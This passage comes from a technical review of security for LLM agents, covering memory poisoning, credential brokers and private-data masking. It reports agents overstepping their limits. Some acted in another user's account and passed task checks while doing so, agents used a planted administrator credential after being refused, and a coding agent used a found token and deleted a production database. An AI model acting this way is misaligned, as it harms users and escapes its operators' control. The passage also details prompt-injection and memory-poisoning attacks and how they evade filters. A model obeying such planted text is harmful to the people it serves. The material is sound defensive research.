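So no session can load the attacker's text and then send an email, whatever the model does. The table shows the results for Gemini 3.1 Pro, which used retrieval memory in every row except the first.

| Configuration | Step blocked | Average utility | Harmonic mean | Attack success rate |
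|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | Storage | 18% | 0% | 5% |
| Retrieval memory, no defence | None | 99% | 99% | 85% |
| Only the user's words stored | Storage | 89% | 70% | 5% |
| No writes after reading untrusted content | Storage | 71% | 0% | 5% |
| Entries limited to 80 characters | Retrieval (partly) | 89% | 88% | 30% |
| Information-flow policy | Sending | 71% | 0% | 0% |

The 5% without memory may come from the email itself, which stays in the inbox where the assistant can read it again.

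The proof for the information-flow policy holds only if the software applies the labels everywhere. Jiang and colleagues found that one of the two tools for reading email failed to update the label that the sending tools check. Even with the policy on, attacks on the model GLM-5 succeeded in 2 of 20 cases with explicit memory and 2 of 20 with Mem0.

### What the averages hide

The utility figures average the success rates for seven kinds of task, and each defence damages different ones.

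| Kind of task | Defences that break or badly damage it |
|---|---|
| Recall a fact the user gave in an earlier session | None |
| Recall such a fact after about a million tokens of other text | None |
| Recall something the assistant itself suggested | Only the user's words stored |
| Read the inbox, and later recall something from that session | No writes after untrusted content |
| Answer an email with details the user has just given | Information-flow policy |
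| Answer an email with facts saved in a session that read the inbox | No writes after untrusted content; information-flow policy |
| Answer an email by combining it with facts from an earlier session | None |

An ordinary average can look respectable when one kind of task has stopped working. The harmonic mean of the success rates $u_1, \dots, u_7$ exposes this:

$$H = \frac{7}{\frac{1}{u_1} + \frac{1}{u_2} + \dots + \frac{1}{u_7}}.$$

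As any one rate approaches zero, $H$ falls to zero however high the other six are, because that rate's reciprocal grows without limit. When the assistant stored only the user's words, its success at recalling its own suggestions dropped from 95% to 25%. If the other six rates were 100%, the average would be 89% and $H$ would be $7/(6+4)$, or 70%, the same as in the results. Under the information-flow policy, $H$ is zero because the assistant can't read an email and answer it in the same session, which is a basic job for an email assistant.

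The policy's rules should also break the last kind of task in the table, which involves both reading the inbox and sending a reply. But the average of 71% matches five of the seven kinds still working, so those replies apparently went out, perhaps because of the labelling fault that Jiang and colleagues found.

The 18% for the assistant without memory says more about the test than about forgetting. Six of the seven kinds of task require something from an earlier session. An assistant that always succeeded at the remaining kind and always failed at the others would average one seventh, or 14%, which is what GPT-5-mini scored without memory. An operator should weight each kind by its share $w_i$ of the real workload:

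$$U = w_1u_1 + w_2u_2 + \dots + w_7u_7.$$

If 90% of requests need nothing from earlier sessions and the assistant handles all of those, forgetting lowers its success rate by at most ten percentage points. Das and colleagues weighted the task types in three different ways. Blocking memory writes after untrusted content did best when most tasks involved recall, and storing only the user's words did best when most involved answering email.

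### What memory adds in long or repeated work

Forgetting does less harm in tests made up of separate tasks. In *Hippo* (Song, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a memory method unrelated to the attack, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted each task several times, compared the attempts and saved a lesson for later tasks. Its success rate rose 8.7 points, from 64.2% to 72.9%, on WebArena, a set of tasks on simulated websites, and 7 points, from 81.5% to 88.5%, on SWE-bench Verified, which consists of real software bugs.

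Adding memory doesn't always help. Two other memory methods scored 64.0% and 64.4% on WebArena, almost the same as an agent with no memory. When Song and colleagues let lessons pile up without merging or removing any, performance improved at first and then fell below the no-memory level.

Memory helps most when work repeats. In *DeltaReplay* (2026), an agent operating phone apps could reuse records of earlier runs. On tasks it had done before, success rose from 80.0% to 90.0% and the time fell from 21.7 to 9.3 seconds. On new tasks built from a familiar template, success rose from 63.6% to 86.4%.

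Agents can keep much of this benefit even if each request starts with a fresh context, because the useful memories are about how to do a job and not about any particular person. Staff can review such lessons and add them to the standing instructions that every request loads. Jiang and colleagues had groups of agents write and approve shared notes on telephone support. The largest groups, with 90 agents, kept only 45 to 64 entries, which raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score on new tasks from 65% to 80%. GLM-5 scored 96% without the notes and hardly improved with them.

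Work that spans several sessions is harder without memory. *MemoryArena* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on chains of tasks in which later steps depend on earlier ones, such as buying a soundbar and then a wall mount that suits it. It did not test an agent without memory, so the results compare ways of remembering. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 13% of the shopping chains and 6% of the long web searches when it kept the full history. The retrieval system that did best on the searches completed 35% of them but only 1% of the shopping chains. No system planned a complete group trip.

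Retrieval can miss facts that an agent needs. In one failure, the agent had bought a compact soundbar, and the rules said that compact models need an articulating mount. A keyword search of its memory returned the rules but not the purchase, so it bought the wrong mount. A purchase record with a field for size would have supplied the missing fact. Remembering was only part of the difficulty. When He and colleagues gave agents the correct results of all earlier steps, success rose by 16 points in mathematics and by five points or less in shopping, travel and web search.

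An agent can also lose track of a rule within a single long task. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) describes a customer-service agent that was about to change a basic-economy flight until a second agent reminded it of an airline rule from many turns earlier. Such reminders are still possible when each request starts with a fresh context, because the notes they rely on need to last only as long as the request.

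### When a long history makes answers worse

An agent sometimes answers better when it forgets. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) uses 100-turn dialogues in which a model has to keep track of something, such as warehouse stock, and answer a question at every turn. With the full history in the context, accuracy fell from about 0.6 to 0.1 within twenty turns, although the questions got no harder. When software replaced the history with an exact summary of the current stock, accuracy was 0.52 to 0.59 higher. Consistency between repeated answers fell much less than accuracy, so there was little sign that the answers were wrong.

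The models in that experiment, including GPT-4o-mini, were small and old. An exact summary also leaves the model with less work to do, so the gap reflects both the benefit of a correct record and the harm done by the history.

*Agentic Context Management for Multi-Turn Human–AI Conversations* (2026) reports a related effect in newer models. A model that misreads a request early tends to repeat the mistake because its own earlier replies stay in the context. The paper's method, AC3, has a separate model restate the task from the user's messages, then discards most of what the assistant said. On tasks that the user reveals piece by piece, AC3 beat keeping the full history in 33 of 36 comparisons across three models, including GPT-5.4. Another model had often failed those tasks, but accuracy also rose on a complete set of 107 database tasks, from 56.1% to 75.7%.

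The separate model had to work out the task without seeing the assistant's replies. When it could see them, accuracy on mathematics fell from 80% to 40%, below the 60% the assistant scored without help.

The result was reversed when agents used tools. Agents handling telephone support completed 68% to 79% of tasks with their full history, but none when software removed all their earlier messages, including the results of their tool calls. They repeated the same lookups until they ran out of steps. AC3 avoided this failure but never did better than the full history. The context is therefore best cleared between requests, because the agent needs its tool results until it finishes the request.

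Records of past successes can mislead an agent too. In *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026), agents did chores in simulated households. Loading full records of earlier tasks cut success from 72.4% to 20.1% for a small model and from 87.3% to 69.4% for a larger one. Records adapted to the new task raised success to 81.3% for the small model and 93.3% for the larger one.

Long histories don't always make answers worse. *BioMem* (2026) tested memory on medical conversations. As histories grew to as many as 238 sessions, one memory system's share of perfect answers fell from about 95% to 74%, but a model given the full history stayed accurate. Part of the fall may be due to differences between the questions asked about short and long histories. For ordinary chat, *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that shortened contexts often led to answers about as good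 as those from the full history, as judged by GPT-5.

### Agents that remember more freely are easier to poison

The settings that make memory useful also give attackers more opportunities. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) reports attacks on two agent programs, Hermes and OpenClaw, running the same model. Hermes saves information more readily and loads its notes at the start of every session, while OpenClaw loads its notes only when the agent calls a search tool. The attacker's text entered memory in 66.67% of cases with Hermes and 34.25% with OpenClaw. Once stored, it affected a later session in 64.70% of cases with Hermes and 17.40% with OpenClaw.

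The share of attempts that worked from start to finish was about 43% for Hermes and 5% for OpenClaw, calculated by multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results. The study used only one model, GPT-OSS-120B, so the exact rates may differ for other models.

Filters missed many of these attacks because the text need not look like a command. One example is a note in a network manual telling staff to re-enter their passwords at a certain website to keep the WiFi working. PromptArmor, the best of four filters, caught 84% of texts with explicit instructions or heavy repetition but only 42.5% of those that resembled ordinary facts or records. Dash and colleagues recommend narrow rules about what an agent may save and a record of where each entry came from, but they did not test either measure separately.

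### Memory that someone has to approve

Letting users see the memory is not enough to prevent attacks. The explicit memory in *Trojan Hippo Bench* was a readable list, but the attack still succeeded 85% of the time with Gemini 3.1 Pro because the assistant saved the text without asking. PerMIT, which Jiang and colleagues developed at Amazon's AWS AI Labs, requires approval before anything from an outside source can leave memory.

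Like CaMeL, it separates a planning model from a reading model. The reading model searches the unapproved memory and passes the planning model only a reference to what it found. To read the content or use it in a sensitive tool, the planning model must send it through a gate. The gate shows the exact text, its source and the user's original instruction to a person or another model, who approves or rejects the request. In the tax example, the attacker's address would appear at the gate before any email could go to it.

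Jiang and colleagues gave a machine-checked proof that every value reaching a sensitive tool was either typed by the user or approved in exactly that form for that tool. The proof doesn't guarantee that the approval was wise or that the content is true. Approvals remain valid for later tasks, so an address the user approved for one email needs no new approval for another.

The table compares PerMIT, where each model judges its own requests at the gate, with retrieval memory that has no defence. A rejection counts as wrongful if it happens in a test with no attack.

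| Model | Retrieval memory: average utility | Retrieval memory: attack success rate | PerMIT: average utility | PerMIT: attack success rate | PerMIT: wrongful rejections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 86% | 0% | 93% | 0% | 13% |
| GLM-5 | 73% | 10% | 88% | 0% | 9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 68% | 80% | 91% | 0% | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 | 99% | 20% | 83% | 0% | 14% |

Utility rose for three models under PerMIT, probably because it also searches memory differently. Within PerMIT, replacing a perfect judge with the model's own judgement lowered utility by between zero and six points. Attack success stayed between 0% and 10% even with a gate that approved everything, so much of the protection in this test came from something other than the approvals. Unlike Das and colleagues, who tuned their attacks to each defence, Jiang and colleagues did not tune theirs to fool the judge. They also did not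 measure how much of people's time the approvals would take, or whether busy staff would start approving everything.

### Memory for one purpose, and records on the server

An operator can also divide memory by purpose. The attack in *Trojan Hippo Bench* works only if text from an email session reappears in a conversation about tax. If the assistant keeps separate stores for the two and searches only the one for the current task, the text cannot reach the tax conversation, though it could still affect later email sessions. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 435 works, suggests recording for each stored item which users and tasks may use it, what it may authorise, where it came from and how to undo its effects. The survey found that research has focused more on storing and retrieving information than on controlling or deleting it.

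Two of the defences that Das and colleagues tested would not work for the clinic, because they assume that the user is trustworthy. The clinic's assistant takes requests from patients, any of whom could be the attacker. If it stored only the user's words, it would still store the attack. If it stopped writing to memory after reading untrusted text, it could not write during any request and would in effect have no memory.

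The clinic can instead keep a case record on its server and load it into each fresh context. Besides the offered slots, which are saved as typed values, the record might hold the patient's current appointment and whether she has replied. The server can fill most fields from events it has checked itself, such as a completed booking, which is more reliable than asking the model to summarise the conversation. Şenol's experiment supports this design, but its summaries were always correct, and a real record will sometimes be wrong.

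The product MemoryLake applies a similar idea to research tasks by keeping confirmed results apart from the raw history and giving them priority in later steps. In *MemoryLake on MemoryArena*, its developers Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) report that an agent using it solved 12 of 20 physics problems, compared with 9 for an agent with the full history. The sample is too small to show a real difference. A model also chose what to store, so these records lack the protection of fields that a server fills.

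Someone has to decide in advance which facts a case record will hold, and the assistant forgets the rest. If a patient mentions that she can't climb stairs, the assistant will have this information for the next request only if the record has a field for access needs or a staff member has written it in her file.

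## How can an agent use a credential it never holds?

The clinic's server can store both the case records and the booking system's password. The server loads a case record into the context because the model needs it to answer the patient. The model doesn't need the password, which only the booking system has to receive. A secret broker holds the password and adds it to each approved request after the request has left the agent.

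### How a pasted key spreads

Suppose the clinic has no broker, and a developer pastes the key for the booking system into the assistant's standing instructions. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) lists the places where such a key can end up. The program sends it to the model with every request and may save it in the conversation history and the logs. A memory system may index it, the model may write it into code, and an error message from a failed call may include it. An attacker needs only one of these copies, because the key works for anyone who has it. Deleting the key from the instructions leaves the other copies in place, so the clinic has to cancel it and get a new one.

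Keys also reach the context without anyone pasting them in. In *SlotGuard*, Xia and Park (2026) describe finding one in an agent's session logs. The agent had run a command that lists the programs running on the machine, and one program's command line contained its key. The agent's software added the list to the context, which it sends to the company that runs the model.

In *How Your Credentials Are Leaked by LLM Agent Skills*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such leaks in skills, which are packages of instructions and code that people share for agents to use. They sampled 17,022 skills from a public marketplace, ran the suspicious ones in a sandbox with fake credentials, and reviewed the results by hand. They found leaks in 520 skills, or 3.1%. The leak was deliberate in 83 of these and the result of developer carelessness in the other 437.

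Debug messages accounted for 73.5% of the weaknesses in the careless skills. A developer prints a token to check that a login works and forgets to remove the line. Agent programs put whatever a skill prints into the context. One skill for Google's office services printed both the access token and the refresh token, which lets its holder get new access tokens. Developers later removed keys from 107 repositories, but the same keys survived in more than 50 independent copies.

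Many leaked keys also stay valid for years. GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked secrets, retested a set of leaked secrets that had been valid in 2022, and more than 64% still worked in January 2026. It also counted 24,008 different secrets in MCP configuration files on public GitHub, of which 2,117 still worked. Popular setup guides had told people to put keys in those files.

### A token that soon expires

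One way to limit the harm is to give the agent a credential that works only briefly and for one purpose. *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)* (Hartman, 2026) recommends this wherever a service supports it. The document is an Internet-Draft, a proposal submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body. The IETF has not endorsed it, and its first version, from March 2026, was valid only until 30 September. A newer draft by Sweeney, valid until January 2027, also aims to keep users' underlying tokens away from agents.

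In Hartman's design, the clinic's assistant starts with a certificate that identifies the agent and session. To move an appointment, it sends the broker a signed request that names the booking system, the action, the appointment and how long it needs access, for example 60 seconds. One part of the broker, which can't read any credentials, checks the request against the policy and, for riskier actions, asks a person. If it approves, it sends a signed decision to a separate part, which fetches the clinic's long-lived credential from a vault and uses it to obtain a short-lived token. The assistant receives the token and calls the booking system directly. When the token expires, the assistant must make a new request.

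Splitting the broker in two prevents an attacker who controls the policy part from reading the credentials, though the attacker can still approve requests. An attacker who controls the part that delivers tokens is more dangerous, because they can intercept the real credentials as that part uses them. Hartman rates this threat as critical.

The agent's request also includes its reason for wanting access. Hartman forbids the policy component from considering this reason, because a hijacked agent would write whatever was most likely to get approval. But the person who approves risky requests does see it, so an attacker can still try to persuade that person.

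A short life limits how much a thief can do with a stolen token. If the token lasts $T$ seconds and the thief can make $r$ calls per second, the thief gets at most

$$rT$$

calls. At 20 calls per second, a 60-second token allows 1,200 calls, enough to open the record of every patient in a small clinic. The token therefore also needs a narrow scope, such as one appointment. Whether that is possible depends on the service, and many older systems can only give access to everything or nothing.

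Hartman adds a protection against theft. The agent creates a private key, the broker ties the token to it, and the agent signs every call with the key. Someone who copies only the token can't use it. This doesn't stop a hijacked agent, which has both the token and the key. It also works only if the service checks the signatures. Posta points out in *Credential Injection Patterns for AI Agents* that GitHub's personal access tokens, ordinary API keys and most tokens for online business software are not checked this way.

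In an early version of Anthropic's hosted agents, the code that Claude wrote ran in the same container as the credentials, so a prompt injection could expose them just by getting Claude to read its own environment. Anthropic decided that narrow tokens were not enough to fix this. *Scaling Managed Agents* explains that relying on narrow tokens means assuming that Claude can't do much with them, "and Claude is getting increasingly smart". Anthropic instead moved the tokens to places that the code can't reach.

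### A broker that attaches the credential later

Hartman's other main design never gives the agent a credential for the service. The clinic's assistant calls the booking tool with a session token instead of a password. The token identifies the assistant and the patient it is calling for. The broker verifies the token, checks the policy, adds the booking system's password and forwards the request. It then returns the booking system's response to the assistant.

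Some services issue a token only after the user personally consents. With the broker Posta describes, the first call to such a service fails and returns a link. The user opens the link in a browser and consents, and the broker stores the resulting token under that user and service. The broker then attaches the token to the user's later calls without showing it to the agent.

The two designs differ in these ways:

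| | Short-lived token | Broker attaches the credential |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent holds | A real credential, for seconds or minutes | No credential for the service |
| Which services it suits | Those that can issue short-lived tokens | Any service whose requests the broker can handle |
| Route of each call | Directly to the service | Through the broker |
| What the broker can inspect | The request for a token | Every request and response |
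| Main costs | A thief can use the token until it expires | Extra delay, a possible bottleneck, and software for each service's format |

Hartman would use short-lived tokens by default and the attaching broker as a fallback. Posta argues for the opposite, because a short-lived token is still a reusable secret inside a system that an attacker may control. Posta's employer sells an attaching broker, but the argument is sound for agents that read untrusted text. Short-lived tokens make more sense for an agent that sends very many calls to a cloud provider, because the provider can issue narrow tokens and a broker would slow the calls down.

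Hartman lists a single point of failure as a weakness of the attaching broker only. But in the token design, an agent also can't get new tokens when the broker is down, so with 60-second tokens the clinic's assistant would stop working a minute later.

Hartman's third option, for older services that can't issue short-lived tokens, is to give the agent the real key and cancel it after the task. He advises against this for anything new, because the key stays valid if the cancellation fails.

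### Corvic's test of its own broker

Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their own company's product, Corvic Security Vault, in September 2026. Code running in Corvic's sandbox can choose a connection, such as the one for GitHub, and the broker adds the credential to requests to that service's address. Before running 16 probes, the team decided what the outcome of each should be.

Some probes looked for the credential inside the sandbox, including in environment variables and 12 places where programs often keep keys. Others checked whether the broker would send it to the wrong destination. Three of those destinations were echo services, which send back a copy of each request, so a wrongly attached credential would have appeared in the reply. The team also required a call to GitHub to succeed, because a sandbox with no network access would also leak nothing.

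All 16 probes had the expected security outcome. GitHub accepted the call although the code contained no credential, and the echo services returned no credential. OpenAI's server rejected a request because it had no authentication. A connection to a Federal Reserve economic data service failed because the broker put the key in a header, while the service requires it in the web address. No credential leaked, and the team counted this failure separately from the security results.

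Sixteen chosen probes can test whether the broker works as designed, but not how common leaks are. The team also had an interest in a good result. The probes were fixed requests rather than attacks by a hijacked model, and none tested what happens when an approved service redirects a request to another address.

The team also scored eight threats by multiplying a rating for likelihood by a rating for impact, each from 1 to 5. The scores are the team's own judgement. Five of them are:

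| Threat | Without the broker | With the broker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone pastes a secret into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| A credential goes to the wrong service | 20 | 4 |
| Someone reuses a stolen long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Prompt injection through outside content | 25 | 12 |
| A connection has more access than it needs | 20 | 15 |

A broker does little to fix connections that have too much access, because it doesn't change what a credential permits. If the booking system's password allows someone to delete every appointment, any request the broker attaches that password to can also delete them all.

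### The broker as a confused deputy

A hijacked assistant can therefore do harm without seeing the password. Suppose the IT-department paragraph tells it to cancel all of next week's appointments. If the broker attaches the password to whatever the assistant sends, the booking system will accept the cancellations. The broker is then a confused deputy, because it uses the clinic's authority on behalf of an attacker.

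To avoid this, the broker needs to check who is asking, where the request is going and what it would do. The patient's identity should come from the website's login, as in the gateway described earlier. An administrator should fix the address for each credential so the model can't choose it. What the request would do needs the closest checking. Kenney and colleagues recommend that ordinary software check the method, the path, the arguments and the volume of requests, and that a person approve actions such as transfers, deletions and bulk exports. A tool gateway already makes many of these checks, so it is simplest to put the broker directly behind the gateway and have the broker accept requests only from there.

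The broker should also check responses for the credential. If an approved service repeats the request's headers in an error message, the agent receives the credential in the response. Corvic's echo services would have caused this if they had been approved destinations. The broker can search each response for the credential it attached, but a simple search would miss it if the service returned it in an encoded form.

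GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) describes agents that hold no secrets, not even the key for calling their own model. GitHub still assumes that a hijacked agent could flood a project with pointless issues or post harmful links, so it holds back everything the agent tries to write. When the agent has finished, software discards any kind of change that the workflow's author didn't allow, limits the number of changes (to three proposed code changes, for example) and removes secrets and unwanted content. Holding back changes suits work that can wait a few minutes, but not an assistant that has to confirm an appointment during a conversation.

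### When an agent uses someone else's account

An agent can use the wrong person's credential even when nobody is attacking it. In *Whose Credential Is It?*, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied agents that keep many users' logins in one shared memory. They used AppWorld, a simulation of 99 users with accounts on services such as Amazon, Gmail and Venmo, and stored 763 past logins in the memory. For 84.7% of the apps a task required, the five notes retrieved from memory included another user's login. The agents seldom used it. DeepSeek Flash did so in none of 60 runs with one style of note and in three of 60 with another.

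The agents behaved very differently when the only login in memory for an app belonged to someone else but was presented as the user's record. Because So and colleagues set up this situation deliberately, the results don't show how often it happens in practice. The table gives the number of runs, out of 35, in which each model acted in the other person's account. Only the text around the login changed between rows.

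| Text around the login | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Luna | Grok 4.7 | gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Record with no owner | 31 | 31 | 28 | 33 | 28 | 28 | 30 |
| Same record, owner's name in a tag at the end | 23 | 28 | 15 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 28 |
| Note on an earlier session, no owner | 9 | 20 | 12 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 18 |
| Same note, owner named in the sentence | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

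When a note gave another person's login without naming the owner, the models used it in 80% to 94% of runs and changed something in that person's account in up to 43%. A tag at the end stopped Grok from misusing the login but made little difference to Sonnet. Naming the owner within the sentence worked for every model that had misused the login when no owner was named. Across two sets of tasks, it reduced misuse from 92 to 1 of 305 matched runs. Telling the agent to use only the current user's credentials was less effective. With that instruction but no owner named, Sonnet still misused the login in 25 of 35 runs.

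Tests that check only whether the agent finished the task can miss this kind of harm. In 29 runs, the agent passed AppWorld's own check while using another person's account. In one of these, DeepSeek bought the requested earbuds with the other person's saved card.

Writing the owner's name next to a stored credential doesn't control access to it. When the agent's memory wrongly named the current user as the owner, DeepSeek used the credential in 32 of 35 runs and Sonnet in 30, with one form of wording. The broker Posta describes avoids this problem by using the identity from the user's sign-in to look up each credential, so the model has no credentials to choose from. If a broker instead takes the user's name from an argument that the model fills in, the agent can still end up in the wrong account.

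### Ways around the broker

The broker checks only the requests that pass through it. If the clinic's assistant can reach the booking system directly and finds an old key in a configuration file, it can bypass the broker. Hartman therefore recommends network rules that block the direct route and requires that the agent have no access to the vault. He also suggests comparing the service's log with the broker's, since a call that appears only in the service's log didn't go through the broker.

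GitHub puts its agents behind a firewall for the same reason. Its agents also need compilers and other software from the host machine, so GitHub lets them read the machine's files but covers selected folders with empty ones. A secret in a folder that nobody thought to cover would remain readable. Saltzer and Schroeder warned about this weakness in lists of prohibitions, and GitHub acknowledges that it is trading some security for usefulness.

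Running the broker on the agent's own machine avoids the delays of a distant broker, which are noticeable because an agent may make hundreds of calls in a row. But according to Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*, a vendor's guide, putting the broker and the agent in separate containers is not enough to make this safe. Containers on one machine share its kernel, the core of the operating system, and a single attack on the kernel can defeat the separation. Hartman describes a version for home users that runs everything on one machine and considers its trust model the same as a large company's, which is hard to reconcile with Infisical's point.

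Many designs accept some of this risk. In *Agyn*, Benkovich and Valkov (2026) describe their company's platform, which runs the agent and each tool server in separate containers. It gives a secret only to the container that needs it, usually a tool server's, and never to the agent's. The containers have separate files and processes, so someone who takes over one tool server can't read another's secrets without also breaking out of its container. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes a similar arrangement in health care, with a credential proxy running beside each agent. A clinic with more to lose could put the broker on a separate machine nearby, reachable only from the agents' private network.

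### One store for every secret

A broker replaces scattered copies of credentials with a central store, which is a more valuable target. Hartman's example is LiteLLM, a gateway that thousands of companies use to reach AI models and that holds their keys for many providers. In March 2026, attackers added a credential-stealing program to LiteLLM's software packages. Hartman cites an estimate that the wider campaign took more than 300 gigabytes of compressed credentials, affecting about 500,000 corporate identities.

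Posta acknowledges the same danger in the broker he describes, whose database holds every user's tokens. He recommends encrypting the tokens and keeping the master key in a separate key-management service that never releases it. Another program then has to authorise each decryption. An attacker who copies the database can't read the tokens, and one who takes over the program that stores them can't decrypt them all with that program's own permissions. Each credential still has to be readable for a moment when the broker uses it.

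Hartman also suggests planting fake credentials that no legitimate request would use. Any attempt to use one sets off an alarm and ends the session. This can reveal an intruder who tries out stolen credentials, but not one who takes only one real credential.

### Knowing which agent acted

If all of the clinic's agents use the same password, the booking system's log shows the same account for every change they make. After a wrongful cancellation, the clinic can't tell from that log which agent made it or for which patient. A broker can worsen this problem by making it easy to share one credential.

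Agyn gives each running agent its own certificate and passes that identity to the services inside the platform, so they can identify the agent calling them. It deletes the network identity when the agent stops. Benkovich and Valkov report no security tests, and they list finer limits on network access and broader coverage of their permission system as unfinished work.

When agents share a password, the outside service can't tell them apart, so the broker has to keep its own record. In Hartman's design, each entry identifies the agent, the service, the action, the decision and whoever approved it, and related entries share a number. The broker stops issuing credentials if it can't write to the log. Posta describes a broker that uses separate tokens for each user, so the outside service's log also shows whose account the agent used. If the two logs agree, an organisation that has to prove who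 opened a file has stronger evidence than one log would provide.

### Hiding other private values

A broker can keep passwords out of the context because the model never needs to read them. Names, file paths and email addresses are harder to keep out because they appear in tool results the model has to work with. SlotGuard, which Xia and Park published in July 2026, replaces these values before the text goes to the company that runs the model. When the model calls a tool, software on the user's side puts the real values back.

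Suppose a file is at `/Users/alice/acme/legal/layoff_bob.pdf`. SlotGuard replaces the first part with a placeholder for the project folder, keeps the word "legal", and replaces the file name with a placeholder for a sensitive document that still ends in ".pdf". The model can tell that this is a legal document in PDF format without learning whose it is. For a value $v$ of type $\tau(v)$, SlotGuard computes the identifier

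$$u_s(v) = \text{HMAC}_{k_s}(\tau(v) \parallel v).$$

HMAC scrambles its input with a secret key, here $k_s$, which is new for every session. The same value gets the same identifier throughout a session, so the model can link repeated mentions, but identifiers from different sessions don't match. SlotGuard replaces credentials with invented values in the same format, because a label such as "API_KEY" can lead the model to respond as if the credential were missing.

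Xia and Park compared this with two simpler methods on 200 artificial tasks. The typed labels in the table follow the rules of VibeGuard, an existing tool that replaces each value with its category and a code.

| Tasks completed with | DeepSeek-V3.2 | GPT-5.4 | Kimi-K2.6 | Llama-3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original text | 100.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |
| Generic labels | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
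| Typed labels | 38.5% | 20.5% | 21.5% | 31.5% |
| SlotGuard | 89.5% | 98.0% | 100.0% | 93.5% |

The models needed to know what kind of path or value they were handling, and SlotGuard preserved enough of that information for them to do nearly as well as with the original text. It also hid all 20,814 characters marked as sensitive in 9,229 file paths. In a separate test with 852 planted credentials, typed labels exposed 23.5% of them because someone could reassemble keys split into pieces. SlotGuard, which tracks the pieces, exposed none.

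These sessions were artificial, and the researchers knew where every secret was. In real text, SlotGuard must detect a private value before replacing it, whereas a broker's secrets are already identified. In a test on 30 file names, SlotGuard's fixed rules found only 40% of the sensitive ones. Adding a small language model on the user's machine raised this to 100%, but each check then took about three quarters of a second. Xia and Park also did not test whether someone could work out the hidden values from the surrounding text. In a patient's file, a rare diagnosis and a date of birth may identify the person even if the name is removed.

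SlotGuard also doesn't stop a hijacked agent from sending private data to an attacker. The model can put a placeholder into an outgoing message, and the local software may replace it with the real value when it runs the tool. The clinic would need a policy for where each value may go. For example, the software could be allowed to restore a patient's phone number for the booking system but not in an email to an unknown address.

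## How much damage can a hijacked agent still do under all three limits?

Tool limits, fresh contexts and secret brokers each restrict a different part of an attack. An example with invented numbers shows how they combine. The clinic has 40,000 patient records, and its assistant handles 200 requests a day. An attack goes unnoticed for ten days, during which the assistant handles 2,000 requests, each from a different patient.

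### The clinic calculation

If one hijacked request can reach $k$ records and the attacker hijacks $m$ requests, the number of exposed records is at most

$$\min(40{,}000,\; k \times m).$$

Without the limits, the assistant has a shell (a tool that runs any command on its machine), a key that opens the whole database, and persistent memory. Here $k$ is 40,000, so a single hijacked request exposes everything. The attacker can also copy the key and use it from another machine, even after the clinic deletes the malicious message and clears the assistant's memory, because the key works until the clinic changes it.

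Now suppose the clinic replaces the shell with typed tools, and the server takes the patient's identity from the login. As long as the attacker can't get the key, $k$ falls to one. But text that the assistant stored on the first day can affect every later request, so the attack can expose up to 2,000 patients, one per request. The real number would probably be lower, because a stored instruction doesn't always work. In MemoryDojo, the attacker succeeded in 21% of later tasks with the memory system A-MEM. At that rate, the attack would expose about 420 patients.

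A fresh context for each request reduces $m$ to one. The exposed record belongs to the patient whose request loaded the attacker's text. If the attacker sent the text from their own account, they expose only their own record. To reach another patient's record, they have to get the text into that patient's request, for example through a letter that staff scan into the patient's file.

If the text is in a source the assistant reads every time, such as a notice about opening hours, the attacker still gets up to 2,000 attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, the expected number of patients affected is $2{,}000p$, or 40 at 2%. A model that is harder to hijack lowers $p$ and therefore this number.

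With the secret broker, the assistant holds only a session token that expires with the request, so the attacker can't reuse it afterwards.

### What changes when one limit is missing

| Limits in place | Records one hijacked request can reach | Hijacked requests | Patients exposed | Access after the request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40,000 | 1 is enough | 40,000 | Until the clinic changes the key |
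| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | None |
| All three, attacker's text in a shared source | 1 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 2,000 | Only through new requests |
| No tool limits | 40,000 | 1 is enough | 40,000 | None |
| No fresh context | 1 | Up to 2,000 | Up to 2,000 | Only through new requests |
| No broker | 1 through the tools, 40,000 with the key | 1 is enough | 40,000 | Until the clinic changes the key |

Without tool limits, the broker becomes a confused deputy and attaches the database credential to any query the hijacked assistant writes. A fresh context for each request doesn't help, because the attack needs only one request. Without the broker, the attacker can use the key from elsewhere only if they can get it out and the database accepts outside connections. If the attacker is the patient receiving the assistant's reply, that reply could carry the key.

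In this example, persistent memory does the least damage, so a clinic that can't introduce all three limits at once should start with the limits on tools and the key. The difference shrinks the longer the attack goes unnoticed. At one new patient per request, poisoned memory could also expose all 40,000 records after 200 days.

Agents sometimes use credentials they find even when no attacker tells them to. Kaya, Bozoğlan and Gündoğdu (2026), in *When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database*, gave agents limited permissions and planted an administrator's credential in a table. Agents used it in 24 of 4,032 trials, mostly after the database had refused a request. The rate was much higher in trials where the agent had seen the credential, and Qwen3.5-9B used it in 20 of 70 of those. The models tested were small, but the paper also describes an incident at the company PocketOS in April 2026.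 A coding agent ran into a credential problem, found a token with excessive permissions in an unrelated file, and deleted the storage volume that held the production database and its backups. The hosting provider recovered the data.

### Harmful use of a permitted action

An attacker can still do anything the policy allows. *Trusted Credentials, Untrusted Behavior* (2026) defines a hijacked agent as one that acts outside its assigned task even though its account and tools permit each action. The clinic's assistant could cancel the current patient's appointment or give her false information about how to prepare for a test.

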